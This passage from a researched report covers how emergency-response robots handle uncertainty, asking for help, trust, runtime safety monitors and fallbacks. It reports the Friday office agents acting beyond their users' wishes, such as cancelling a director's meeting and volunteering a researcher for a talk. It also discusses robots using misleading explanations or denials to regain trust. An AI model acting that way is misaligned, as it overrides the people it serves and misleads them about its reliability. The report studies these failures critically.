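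These results come from conditions very different from a gas search. The target success rates ranged from 35 to 80 per cent, and the expert was another trained model that answered every request.

### What the guarantee covers

A guarantee of 90 per cent is an average, and it can hide large differences between settings. Suppose a robot is given 100 tasks, 80 in offices and 20 in machine halls. It gets 78 of the office tasks right but only 12 of those in machine halls. The robot meets the target overall, but a crew fighting a fire in a machine hall has a robot that is right only 60 per cent of the time.

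The guarantee also applies only to conditions like those in which the service collected its past tasks. If it collected them in clear air, the guarantee doesn't cover smoke, which could make a doorway look like a wall. The robot might then give 0.80 to the wrong corridor and very little to the right one. With a threshold of 0.25 set from searches in clear air, only the wrong corridor would seem plausible, and the robot would drive on without asking. A bent wheel or a damaged sensor could have the same effect.

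When Karli and colleagues moved the objects in their toy kitchen and added unfamiliar ones, the conformal guarantee no longer applied. The method erred towards caution and made many needless requests for help, but a fire service can't count on it to ask too often rather than too rarely.

Even an improvement to the robot can invalidate the threshold. R2-VLA stores the expert's corrections and uses them in later tasks, so the same picture may later lead to a different movement. Liu and colleagues therefore repeat the calibration with new test tasks after each update. A fire service would have to do the same after updating the software or installing a new camera, and it would need separate tests in smoke to get a guarantee for smoke.

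KnowNo also assumes that the person always gives the right answer when it is among the options. Suppose the robot asks for help in 60 per cent of tasks and the person chooses wrongly in a tenth of those. Up to 6 more tasks in 100 would then fail, which could lower the success rate from 90 to 84 per cent.

### When nobody answers

All of these methods depend on someone replying. The robot at the printing works may correctly decide that it needs help but be unable to reach anyone because its radio isn't working.

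*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes how this problem arose in an office. Each user at a University of Southern California research institute had a software agent called Friday that rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and found speakers. Friday learned from examples when to decide for itself and when to ask. At first, it waited indefinitely for an answer after asking, while colleagues sat in the meeting room not knowing whether its user was coming.

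The team then had Friday decide for itself if the user hadn't replied within five minutes. This led to new errors:

- One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division's director because it had drawn too general a rule from its examples.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when its time limit ran out.
- A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he didn't want to give.

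A time limit forces the agent to decide but doesn't make it better at deciding. Five minutes was also the wrong limit for many questions. Users took about five minutes to answer at their desks, but about an hour on a handheld device and two days to decide whether to give a presentation.

Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with transfer-of-control strategies, which are planned sequences of steps that either pass the decision to someone or allow more time for it. In the strategy written H(5)A, the human has five minutes to decide before the agent decides instead. In a longer strategy, the agent might ask the user, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes despite the inconvenience to everyone else, and decide only if there is still no answer. A search robot could gain time by searching another room while it waits to hear which door to take.

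The robot should take the decision back when the expected loss from further waiting exceeds the advantage of the supervisor's judgement over its own. Suppose the supervisor's decision about a valve is worth 10 units on average, the robot's own is worth 4, and each minute of waiting loses 1. If she has a 50 per cent chance of answering in any minute, the average wait is two minutes, and asking is worth 10 − 2 = 8. If the chance is only 10 per cent, the average wait is ten minutes and asking is worth 10 − 10 = 0, which is less than 4, so the robot should decide at once.

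If neither the chance of an answer nor the harm from each minute of waiting ever changes, a robot that hears nothing for a minute faces the same choice as before. Scerri and colleagues show that an agent that was right to ask should then wait indefinitely. In a gas leak, both are likely to change. Waiting becomes more dangerous as gas builds up, and silence suggests that the radio has failed. A supervisor with a 50% chance of answering in any given minute would stay silent for five minutes only about once in 32 cases.

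Delaying is most useful to a robot when there is a moderate chance that its supervisor will answer. The robot gains little by delaying if the supervisor is about to reply anyway, and nothing if the radio is dead.

The revised agents worked out their strategies from estimates of response times, the quality of each party's decisions and the harm caused by delay. They made thousands of decisions over several months, and their designers report that these were consistently sensible. Users could also forbid particular actions. A fire service would find such estimates harder to make, because gas leaks are much rarer than office meetings and give it less to learn from.

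### When every robot asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed. The delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended its service and told the cars to pull over.

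The consequences are clearer in independent accounts. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported on a public hearing in March 2026. It said that over 1,500 cars stalled and that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters heading to two fires, one of them at the substation.

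Waymo's figure of 7,000 is for successful crossings, so it doesn't conflict with the number of stalled cars. Neither account includes how many requests the staff received or how long the cars waited. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote staff to cars.

When many cars ask for help at once, the queue can grow quickly. As a rough estimate, if 70 assistants were on duty, about as many as in February 2026, and each answer took 30 seconds (an invented figure), they could handle 140 requests a minute. If 1,500 cars asked at the same moment, the last would wait almost 11 minutes.

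Each car's request may have been reasonable by itself, but the cars all became uncertain for the same reason, so their requests came together. Average asking rates, like those reported for KnowNo and R2-VLA, don't measure how often requests coincide. A company that staffs for an average day will have too few people when something unusual happens everywhere at once, which is also when a wrong decision may do the most harm.

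Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its service was new, and that it is now adapting them to the service's current size. It is giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This makes sense when hundreds of cars have the same question, since staff can answer it once for all of them, but it doesn't help if each car is stuck behind a different obstacle.

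A fire crew with six robots could have the same problem if smoke spreads through the building and all six ask for help at once. The supervisor could answer the most urgent request first, but the robots would need a way to compare a possible casualty in one room with a blocked exit in another.

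## How can a design keep trust in line with what the robot can do?

A robot that detects its own uncertainty still has to communicate that uncertainty to the people who depend on it. Ideally, they follow the robot when it is right and refuse when it is wrong. A design that only raises trust makes people follow more of the wrong directions as well as more of the right ones.

In an invented comparison, a guide robot is right 90 per cent of the time, and a fire service can fit it with one of two displays. With display A, people follow 95 per cent of its right directions and 80 per cent of its wrong ones. With display B, they follow 85 per cent and 30 per cent. A correct choice means following a right direction or refusing a wrong one, so the shares of correct choices are

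A: 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.875

B: 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.835

Display A looks better. But following a wrong direction can lead someone into gas, while refusing a right one may only lose time. Suppose following a wrong direction costs 10 units and refusing a right one costs 1. The average cost per direction is then

A: 0.9 × 0.05 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.80 × 10 = 0.845

B: 0.9 × 0.15 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.30 × 10 = 0.435

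The average cost with display B is about half that with display A. Display A is barely better than having no robot, since someone who refused every direction would have an average cost of 0.9.

With these follow rates, display B is better whenever following a wrong direction does more than 1.8 times as much harm as refusing a right one. The choice also depends on how often the robot is right. Even if following a wrong direction does 10 times as much harm, display A is better when the robot is right more than about 98 per cent of the time, because people with display B refuse too many right directions.

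Most experiments on robot design measure only how much people trust a robot or how many follow it. By that measure, A would look far better than B, because people follow 93.5 per cent of all directions with A and 79.5 per cent with B.

### Showing the plan, the reasons and the uncertainty

Under the situation-awareness-based transparency model, a machine should show its plan, its reasons, and what it expects to happen, including how uncertain it is. These match the three parts of situation awareness. The tablet at the printing works might show that the robot is heading for the fourth room by the rear corridor, that it chose this route to avoid gas in the front corridor, and that it is unsure whether the rear door is open.

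The robot's reason for its plan is useful because the supervisor can compare it with what she knows. If a colleague has just closed the gas valve at the front, she can see that the reason may be out of date. An arrow on a map with no reason would give her nothing to check. But she has to read the plan and the reason while doing other work. If the radio fails, the tablet will keep showing an old plan, and she may not notice unless it also shows the time of the last update.

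Showing a robot's uncertainty can also mislead people. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* that the way a display presents confidence changes how people use that information. If the robot is overconfident, showing 95 per cent confidence beside a wrong direction would make the supervisor more likely to accept that direction.

The cleaner has no tablet, but she can watch the robot move. Pagliarani and colleagues distinguish predictable motion, which an observer who knows the goal would expect, from legible motion, which reveals the goal early. The two can conflict. A robot that swings wide to the left makes it obvious it is heading for the left-hand door, but someone who already knew that might find the detour strange.

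### Explanations

An explanation can persuade people whether or not it is true. In their 2020 evacuation study, Nayyar and colleagues again used the virtual office where a robot that has already made a detour leads one way while a crowd runs the other. They varied the robot's message, and about 60 people saw each version.

| The robot's message | Share who followed it |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| An invitation to follow | 22% |
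| The invitation, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| The invitation, "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| The invitation, "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

Only the last two messages had a statistically reliable advantage over silence, so the increases for the bare invitation and the empty reason could be due to chance. The figure for silence came from an earlier study.

The most persuasive message was also misleading, because both exits were equally far away. Nobody could check the claim in time, so it would probably have persuaded just as many people if the robot's exit had been blocked. The robot never gave wrong directions in the experiment, so the results can't show whether explanations help people refuse them. People seem more likely to refuse wrong directions if the robot gives a reason they can check, such as smoke at the end of the other corridor.

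Longer explanations did not help. A five-sentence message about the robot's knowledge and camera persuaded 39 per cent of people, compared with 42 per cent for the short claim about the exit. It also added about seven and a half seconds to the evacuation, though this delay is less certain than reported because the paper's test statistic and p-value for it do not match.

An explanation can also correct a mistaken loss of trust. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot partner. Halfway through, the robot refused to help with a fire for 30 seconds because it was leading someone out of the building, which the player could not see. Half the players read only that it was busy, while the rest read that it had to help someone evacuate first.

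Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 during the game. The explanation did little to limit the drop in trust after the refusal, but it helped trust recover a lot more. The refusal cut the average from about 8 to 4.7 with the explanation and 4.3 without it. By the end, the average had recovered to 7.9 with the explanation and 6.2 without it.

Results from a longer questionnaire, given before and after the game, are less encouraging. Trust fell by 6.4 points out of 100 without the explanation and by 5.8 with it. Webb and colleagues treat only the larger drop as significant, but the two drops are almost the same size. Players also had to use the robot for some fires, so the game does not show whether the explanation would have kept them from abandoning the robot.

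### Letting people see failures first

Pagliarani and colleagues note that drivers of partly automated cars often learn what the car cannot do by watching it fail on the road. They propose "capability onboarding", in which people experience a robot's limits in structured sessions before they use it unsupervised. The sessions would also show what the robot does well, so that people don't trust it too little.

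This could achieve more than either display. Suppose the invented guide robot gives 100 directions, 80 in clear air, of which 78 are right, and 20 in smoke, of which 12 are right. It is still right 90 per cent of the time. A supervisor who has learned to follow it in clear air and ignore it in smoke would follow two wrong directions and refuse 12 right ones. Weighted as before, these errors total 32 units, or 0.32 per direction, compared with 0.435 for display B.

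To match her trust to what the robot can do, a supervisor has to learn when it fails. She may learn little from seeing it make a mistake in a different task, as the Georgia Tech fire experiment suggests, so a fire service should let its supervisors watch the robot lose its way in artificial smoke.

The proposal is untested and has practical limits. The supervisor would need new sessions from time to time, because a software update can change which tasks the robot fails at, and sensors wear out while her confidence grows. Another limit is that the cleaner will never have had a session.

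### Warnings and judging first

A warning lowers trust without requiring practice, but a general reminder that robots make mistakes may lower trust in both right and wrong directions. If such a warning made people with display A 15 percentage points less likely to follow any direction, they would follow 80 per cent of the right ones and 65 per cent of the wrong ones. The average cost would fall only from 0.845 to 0.83.

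The drone-strike simulation by Holbrook and colleagues suggests that general warnings can have little effect. The robot told participants that it could make mistakes, but they still reversed most of their answers when it disagreed. Every participant heard this warning, so the study can't show how they would have acted without it.

People may not change their behaviour even when they trust a robot less. Pagliarani and colleagues cite an experiment in which people carried out irreversible and privacy-sensitive requests from a visibly faulty home robot, even though they rated it as less reliable. Designers could give a more useful warning by naming the condition and explaining what to do, for example that the gas sensor needs 30 seconds to recover after a high reading and that the crew should ignore it until then.

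Pagliarani and colleagues also cite research in which people with low expectations of a robot were less disappointed by it and judged it more favourably. This may reassure suppliers who worry that warnings will put buyers off.

A design can also have the supervisor judge for herself before she sees the robot's answer. The robot then can't influence her judgement, and a disagreement can alert her to a mistake. Suppose the question is whether a room is empty, the robot is right 90 per cent of the time, she is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree in 26 cases out of 100, and the robot is wrong in 8 of those. A disagreement therefore raises the chance that the robot is wrong from 10 to about 31 per cent, which is a good reason to look again.

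Judging before seeing the robot's answer helps only if the person treats a disagreement as a reason to look again instead of giving way. Participants in the drone simulation judged first, and most still gave way. The simulation had no group that saw the robot's answer first, so it cannot show whether the order helped. Judging first also takes time, which is acceptable for a supervisor reviewing video of a room but not for someone leaving a burning building.

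### Repairing trust after a failure

After a failure, a robot can apologise, promise to do better, explain what happened or deny that it was at fault. Researchers call this trust repair, though the robot may still be just as likely to fail.

In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner tested when such messages work. They analysed the choices of 319 people in an online simulation. A robot led each person to a meeting room, either directly or by a detour through another room. An alarm then sounded, and they had 30 seconds to get out. The robot guided them towards an unmarked exit, while a sign pointed to a marked one about equally far away. Of the people it had led directly to the meeting room, 71 per cent followed the robot, compared with 24 per cent of those it had taken on the detour.

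Some of the robots that had taken the detour apologised or promised to be a better guide, either on reaching the meeting room or during the emergency. Others claimed during the emergency that their exit was closer. Neither the apology nor the promise reliably increased the share of people who followed the robot when it was given in the meeting room. During the emergency, all three messages raised that share to about the level of the robot that had taken no detour.

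Robinette and colleagues suspect that a promise about "next time" has little effect because there may never be a next time. The evidence that timing matters is stronger for promises than for apologies, since the difference between early and late apologies could be due to chance. The team excluded the 29 per cent of people who could not identify the robot's message afterwards, so the results apply to those who took the message in.

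Robinette and colleagues conclude that a robot should wait and address its mistake when someone next has to decide whether to trust it. That may be the best way to get people to follow the robot, but the supervisor needs to know about a fault at once because it may affect her other decisions. The robot could report the fault immediately and repeat the message when she next has to rely on it.

#### Results since 2025

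Robots' attempts to repair broken trust usually have little effect. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) reports on a meta-analysis by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of 22 studies with 3,763 participants. Repair messages had a statistically significant effect compared with saying nothing, but Esterwood calls it "so small that it's not practically meaningful". Apologies and explanations worked best.

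The hospital delivery experiment by Mangalindan and colleagues helps explain why the results vary. A message can keep someone from losing trust or restore trust that is already low, and the team estimated the probability of each effect after a failed delivery.

| Message after a failure | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | 0.88 | 0 |
| Short explanation | 0.83 | 0 |
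| Long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |

Even the long explanation restored low trust only half as often as a successful delivery did (0.21). The estimates come from 16 people, so the small differences between messages may not be real.

Denial kept trust high in this experiment, but it has worked poorly in others. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) found that denial made people more uncomfortable than an apology or an offer of compensation. In *I don't believe you* (2019), a study with 82 participants, people were more likely to retaliate against a robot that denied a breach of integrity. The delivery robots blamed wrong room information or an absent recipient, and both explanations were easy to believe. Denial probably works less well when the robot seems to have acted in bad faith.

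An apology may also restore the wrong kind of trust. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 students worked with a four-legged robot that fetched foam bricks and counted stock. After a failure, the robot showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. In the fetching task, trust fell from 76.5 to 57.0 out of 100 after the failure and rose to 65.6 after the apology, recovering 44 per cent of the lost trust. In the counting task, the recovery was 38 per cent.

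After the robot failed the fetching task and apologized, ratings of its warmth rose to the high 70s, higher than at the start, while ratings of its competence recovered only to the low 60s. This difference is reasonable, because an apology is evidence of good manners. But an overall trust score combines warmth and competence, so it can rise even if people have learned nothing about the robot's ability. Everyone received the apology, so some of the recovery might have happened without it.

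How well an explanation repairs trust also depends on the reason for the failure. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), an explanation restored every aspect of trustworthiness after an error, but only the partner's perceived ability after a deliberate choice. In a study by Webb and colleagues, however, the robot also chose not to help, and players who read its explanation rated its integrity higher after the game than before. Players may have forgiven the choice because the robot was rescuing someone.

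After repeated failures, a robot's words do less to restore trust. According to *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), no message fully restored a robot's perceived ability or integrity after three failures. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites research in which a broken promise reduced trust in a robot more than a failure after a simpler message did. Compensation may work better than words. In *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025), it was the most effective response from a robot that repeatedly broke people's trust.

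Researchers are still looking for better messages. In *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology*, Kim, Cha and Jo (2026) plan to test apologies that include jokes. They expect the jokes to help after small errors but think they might backfire after serious ones, so a fire service probably doesn't need the results.

#### When the fault remains

The weak effect of repair messages is a problem only if people should trust the robot again, and in the delivery experiment they mostly should not have. The robots apologised, made promises and gave explanations, but they still failed so often that people earned 17.5 more points per delivery by steering a robot than by sending it off alone. People with high trust sent it off alone in all simple deliveries, and people with low trust did so in about half. By these figures, a message that moved someone from low to high trust would have lowered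 their score by more than eight points per simple delivery, although it would have spared them the effort of steering.

One of the long explanations was that a camera had been smudged and a member of staff had cleaned it. If that is true, people have a good reason to trust the robot more, and the supervisor could confirm it by looking at the picture. If nobody has cleaned the lens, the same explanation causes overtrust. Mangalindan and colleagues reject false denials for a similar reason, and their objection applies equally to false promises.

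A robot should try to repair trust only if it was never at fault or if someone has fixed the problem. Otherwise it should describe the fault and what it affects. If its gas sensor is failing, it can report that its gas readings are unreliable but its map is still accurate. The supervisor would then stop using the robot to declare rooms safe, but could still use it to find a way through the building.

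### Doing no harm and being authoritative

In 2021, Wagner proposed five principles for evacuation robots. A robot should do no harm, communicate with as many kinds of people as possible, be authoritative, attract attention while keeping interactions short, and evacuate as many people as it can as quickly as possible when the situation demands it.

Giving a robot authority can conflict with making sure it does no harm. Wagner wants robots to use police-style lights, forceful gestures and commands so that people obey. This could save people who would otherwise ignore an alarm, as he says people typically do. But if the robot is wrong, a commanding one would lead more people into danger than a hesitant one, and Wagner warns that evacuees may follow a broken or lost robot.

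Wagner would allow evacuation robots only in situations where developers can reasonably guarantee no harm, and only after they have shown that the system will do none. He thinks having no robot is better than having one that may increase the risk. A robot's authority would do no damage if it never gave a wrong direction, but a guarantee based on a test in clear corridors may not hold in a fire. Wagner recommends yearly testing and acknowledges that after a change to the building, a robot could lead people to an exit that no longer exists.

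Taken literally, the rule would also forbid almost every robot, since any robot may increase the risk for someone. It would forbid a robot that saved 50 people but delayed one, even though that robot would do well under the principle of evacuating as many people as possible.

The robot's authority could instead depend on its current information. It might use its lights and commands only while it has recent evidence that the exit is open, and otherwise move aside and tell people to follow the signs. In the invented comparison, the more persuasive display was better only if the robot was right more than about 98 per cent of the time. A fire service could set a similar threshold for commands, but it would have to measure the robot's accuracy in realistic conditions.

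Wagner also limits how a robot may use its authority. He considers threats, and the general use of lies or exaggeration to gain compliance, likely to be unethical. He would, however, allow a robot to withhold distressing news, such as the death of a relative, if hearing it might stop someone from leaving. By this standard, a real robot should not tell people there is a closer exit unless there is one, even though that claim worked well in his own group's simulations.

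### What appearance and voice suggest

People form expectations of a robot before it does anything. Pagliarani and colleagues argue that fiction has taught people to read large eyes and soft features as kindness, and an armoured humanoid shape as competence. They cite research in which cuteness made a robot's face seem more trustworthy, and a study in which one short encounter with a soft gripper increased people's trust in robots. A soft gripper can still press too hard if its controller fails.

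Voice can have a similar effect. Naderi and colleagues cite evidence that a natural-sounding voice can increase trust and compliance, and the talking robots in the drone simulation were slightly more persuasive than the one that used text. At the printing works, the cleaner could not judge the map behind the directions by how fluently the robot spoke.

Looking human can also be a disadvantage for a robot. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* describes research in which people thought a human-like robot had less integrity than a machine-like one when it apologised, denied a mistake or made a promise.

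Some features of a robot's appearance help people understand it. Wagner reports that a robot with a changeable display and several arms gave the clearest directions of the designs his group tested. The display and arms may also make the robot look more competent than it is. A fire service could keep the parts that show people where to go and drop a friendly face that only makes the robot more likeable.

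### Standard signals for ability and limits

Pagliarani and colleagues propose that all robots use standard signals, like traffic signals, to show what they can and cannot do. People could then apply what they learned from one robot to the next. This would help when a neighbouring brigade brings a robot that nobody on the crew has used. A common symbol could show that the robot has not passed a test in smoke, and a common light could show that it has lost its radio link.

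Unlike a red traffic light, which always means stop, a robot's low-confidence signal is only as reliable as the robot's estimate of its own confidence. A robot that mistakes a wall of smoke for an open corridor may show no warning. Fixed labels based on independent tests would be more dependable than signals the robot controls, but they cannot show that a sensor has recently broken.

Standardisation could also spread overtrust. If people learn from reliable robots that a green light means a safe route, they may follow an unreliable robot that shows the same light. Manufacturers would need to meet a common standard of accuracy before using the signal. Someone else would have to check that they meet it, because manufacturers gain from making their robots look capable.

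Pagliarani and colleagues offer a framework and no experiment, but they suggest how to test such designs. Researchers would compare what people think a robot can do with its measured abilities, and report overestimates and underestimates separately. They would also record how often people step in and how often people avoid the robot needlessly. A test of an evacuation signal should include wrong directions as well as right ones, with enough smoke in the corridor to show whether anyone can see the light.

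## What should limit a robot when nobody can intervene?

Signals and labels help only if someone is there to read them. Once the radio fails at the printing works, the robot needs limits that work when nobody is watching. The simplest are fixed bounds on where it may go, how fast it may drive and how hard it may push. Engineers can build some of these into the hardware, for example by choosing a motor too weak to crush a hand, so that no software error can make the robot exceed them.

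A speed limit is especially useful because the energy of a collision grows with the square of the speed. A 50-kilogram robot carries 25 joules at 1 metre per second but only about 6 at half that speed. A slower robot also needs less room to stop. However, a fixed limit that is safe beside an open shaft is needlessly slow in an empty hall, so designers often add a limit that depends on the situation.

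### A monitor that can overrule the controller

The software that steers a robot may include a neural network that nobody can check completely. In the Simplex architecture, engineers put a simpler, tested safeguard between this software and the motors. This is a form of runtime assurance, which means checking a system's behaviour while it works. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains that engineers certify the safeguard in advance but not the more complex steering software.

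*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a monitor that detects when a safety limit is about to be breached, a backup controller that supplies a safe action, and decision logic that chooses whether the main or backup controller's command reaches the motors. The backup can be crude. In Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from flying into the ground, it is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

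*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) describes a safeguard that predicts, in each cycle, the state that the main controller's command would lead to. If that state is safe, the safeguard passes the command through unchanged. Otherwise, it substitutes a command from a backup controller.

Suppose the robot is driving at 1 metre per second towards a line the crew has drawn around an open shaft. The monitor runs ten times a second, and the robot needs 0.2 metres to brake.

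| Distance to the line | Distance after the next 0.1 s | Room needed to brake | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 m | 0.35 m | 0.20 m | The command goes through |
| 0.35 m | 0.25 m | 0.20 m | The command goes through |
| 0.25 m | 0.15 m | 0.20 m | The backup brakes, and the robot stops 0.05 m short |

The command in the third row would have kept the robot short of the line but left it too little room to brake. A monitor that checked only for crossing the line would have intervened only when the robot was 0.05 metres away, and the robot would have slid 0.15 metres past the line. So a state counts as safe only if the backup can still rescue the robot from it.

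Engineers usually calculate these safe states cautiously, so the backup sometimes interrupts a robot that could have carried on. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) reduce these unnecessary interruptions by choosing among several backup controllers and recalculating the safe states for current conditions. They report that their design kept mobile robots safe when they deliberately introduced faults and when the main controller had learned to drive by imitating examples.

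The backup itself may be hard to prove safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace this proof. In one of its case studies, neural networks steered groups of F-16 aircraft without collisions, although the networks occasionally produced unsafe commands.

A safeguard also has to stay switched on, unlike the emergency braking that Uber disabled in its Tempe test car.

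### What a monitor misses

The monitor in the table gets the robot's position only from sensors. If the wheels have slipped and the robot is half a metre further forward than its map shows, the monitor will let it drive into the shaft. The monitor also relies on a predicted braking distance. If a wet floor doubled that distance to 0.4 metres, the robot would stop 0.15 metres past the line even though the monitor had worked as designed.

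A monitor also cannot enforce a limit that nobody gave it. If it checks only for walls and shafts, it will let the robot drive onto a weakened floor or close the door that is the cleaner's only way out.

A series of safe movements can also ruin a mission. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that earlier work mostly checks for immediate dangers such as collisions, and proposes also checking whether a command leaves the rest of the mission feasible. The invented robot might have just enough battery left to get out of the building. Driving into a fourth room would break no rule about walls or shafts, but the robot would run out of power before it could bring its readings back. An engineer could add a rule about the battery, though each new rule makes the monitor more complicated and harder to test.

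### Keeping a distance from people

A person moves while the robot is reacting and braking, so the robot has to start stopping well before they meet. Engineers call the gap it needs the protective distance:

protective distance = human speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot speed × reaction time + robot's stopping distance + margins

The robot's reaction time runs from the moment its sensors could detect the person until it starts to brake. The margins allow for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are, and for an outstretched arm that the sensors may miss.

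Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second while it drives at 1 metre per second. It takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.4 to stop, covers 0.2 metres while braking, and has margins of 0.2 metres:

1.6 × 0.5 + 1.0 × 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.3 metres

The person's own movement accounts for 0.8 metres of this. The next table changes one condition at a time and assumes the same brakes.

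| Condition | Protective distance |
|---|---|
| As above | 1.3 m |
| The robot drives at 0.25 m/s | 0.56 m |
| The person runs at 4 m/s | 2.5 m |
| The robot takes 1 second longer to react | 3.9 m |

A safety distance based on walking speed is too short for someone fleeing a fire. Slow detection is an even bigger problem, because the robot and the person both keep moving until the robot reacts.

The formula ensures that the robot is standing still when the person reaches it, but not that it is out of the way. In a corridor 1.5 metres wide, nobody could pass the robot without coming inside the protective distance, so it would stop each time and become an obstacle.

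### Fallbacks after lost contact or a fault

The right fallback depends on whether the robot has lost its radio link or developed a fault. A robot that has only lost its link can still drive as well as before, but a fault may have damaged the ability that the fallback needs. For example, a robot that can no longer determine its location should not try to drive home.

| Fallback | Where it works | Main danger |
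|---|---|---|
| Stop and brake | A wheeled robot on a clear floor | It blocks the way, and its findings stay inside |
| Hold position under power | A drone or balancing robot during a short radio failure | The battery runs out |
| Return to the last point of contact | A robot that still knows its route | The route may have changed |
| Finish the task and leave | A task with no step that needs approval | A mistake continues for a long time |
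| Power down | A robot whose moving parts are the danger | It may fall, and it can no longer report its position |

Many machines stop by default, which is usually safe for a wheeled robot in an open room. But a drone that stops its motors 3 metres up hits the floor in about 0.8 seconds, at nearly 8 metres per second. Two-legged robots can fall too. In ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, Carole Franklin of the American automation association A3 explains that some robots stay upright without power, while others need constant control to keep their balance. If an emergency stop cuts the power to a robot that needs this control, the robot can fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. Such a robot needs a way to sit or kneel first, and enough stored energy to do so.

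A robot that stays upright can still cause harm by standing in the wrong place. A search robot that stops in a fire doorway could hold up people trying to leave, as Waymo's stalled taxis held up an ambulance.

#### The choice for the gas search

For the robot at the printing works, the best fallback is to return to the last place where it had radio contact. It should first move clear of any doorway and wait about ten seconds in case the radio recovers. Then it should drive back slowly, only over floor it has already crossed.

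Suppose the last good signal was 15 metres back. At half a metre per second, the robot can return there in 30 seconds and send its stored readings. The supervisor can then decide whether to send it on without a link. Searching the other three rooms first might take ten minutes, during which nobody would notice a faulty gas sensor or a wrong turn.

Someone may be lying unconscious in the fifth room, and returning delays the robot by a little over a minute, including the wait and the drive back in, plus the time the supervisor takes to decide. That delay could matter, but returning also lets the crew learn sooner what the robot has already found. If the crew expects thick walls to block the radio, it can authorise the whole search before the robot goes in.

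The robot needs a different fallback in some situations. If it is leading the cleaner out when the link fails, it should continue to the exit instead of leaving her in a corridor. If its way back is blocked or it has lost its position, it should stop against a wall, clear of doors, with its lights on.

None of these fallbacks is safe if the robot can ignite the gas. A stopped robot still has live circuits, and powering it down can create a spark when a switch opens. The robot therefore needs explosion protection before it enters, whatever it does when the radio fails.

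### What the safety standards cover

A thoroughly revised edition of ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, came out in February 2025. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the standard's second part lists safety functions and gives each a default performance level, a grade for how reliably the function must work.

| Safety function | What it does | Default level |
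|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Ends all hazardous functions | c |
| Protective stop | Ends the hazardous functions that protective devices control | d |
| Reduced speed | Keeps the robot at or below 250 millimetres per second | d |

Level d means less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average, and level c less than three. Designers can choose a different level if a more detailed risk assessment justifies it. The emergency stop has the lowest default of the three, perhaps because a person has to press it, whereas a protective stop can be automatic and has to work when nobody is paying attention.

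The second part also includes earlier guidance on robots that share a space with people. One method is to monitor speed and separation, as in the protective-distance calculation. Another is to limit power and force so that contact doesn't injure anyone. The standard gives limits for pressure and force, and distinguishes clamping a person's hand from pushing their arm aside. It also adds a normal stop for routine use, such as at the end of a shift, during which the robot must not drop its load.

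Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026), regulators have presumed since 7 September 2026 that a manufacturer who follows both parts meets the Machinery Directive requirements those parts cover. A new regulation replaces the directive on 20 January 2027, and the decision's list of standards lapses the same day.

Robots that balance actively don't yet have their own finished standard. Work on one, ISO 25785-1, began in May 2025. Franklin told ZDNet Korea that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part and aimed to publish it in about May 2028. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation, still an early stage. A project to adopt it as a European standard began in January 2026, according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*.

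A fire service couldn't use ISO 10218 or the ISO 25785-1 draft to establish whether its search robot is safe. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots and the installations around them. The ISO 25785-1 draft covers workplaces closed to the public and excludes robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control. It also doesn't cover hazards from underground use, nuclear environments or explosive atmospheres, so a legged robot could meet every requirement in the draft and still ignite a gas leak.

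### Can models recognise physical danger?

General-purpose AI models now plan robots' tasks, and some can refuse an order that looks dangerous. The best-known tests of this ability are Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks, which began with *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). In that paper, AI models also wrote safety rules for robots in plain language, based on examples of undesirable situations.

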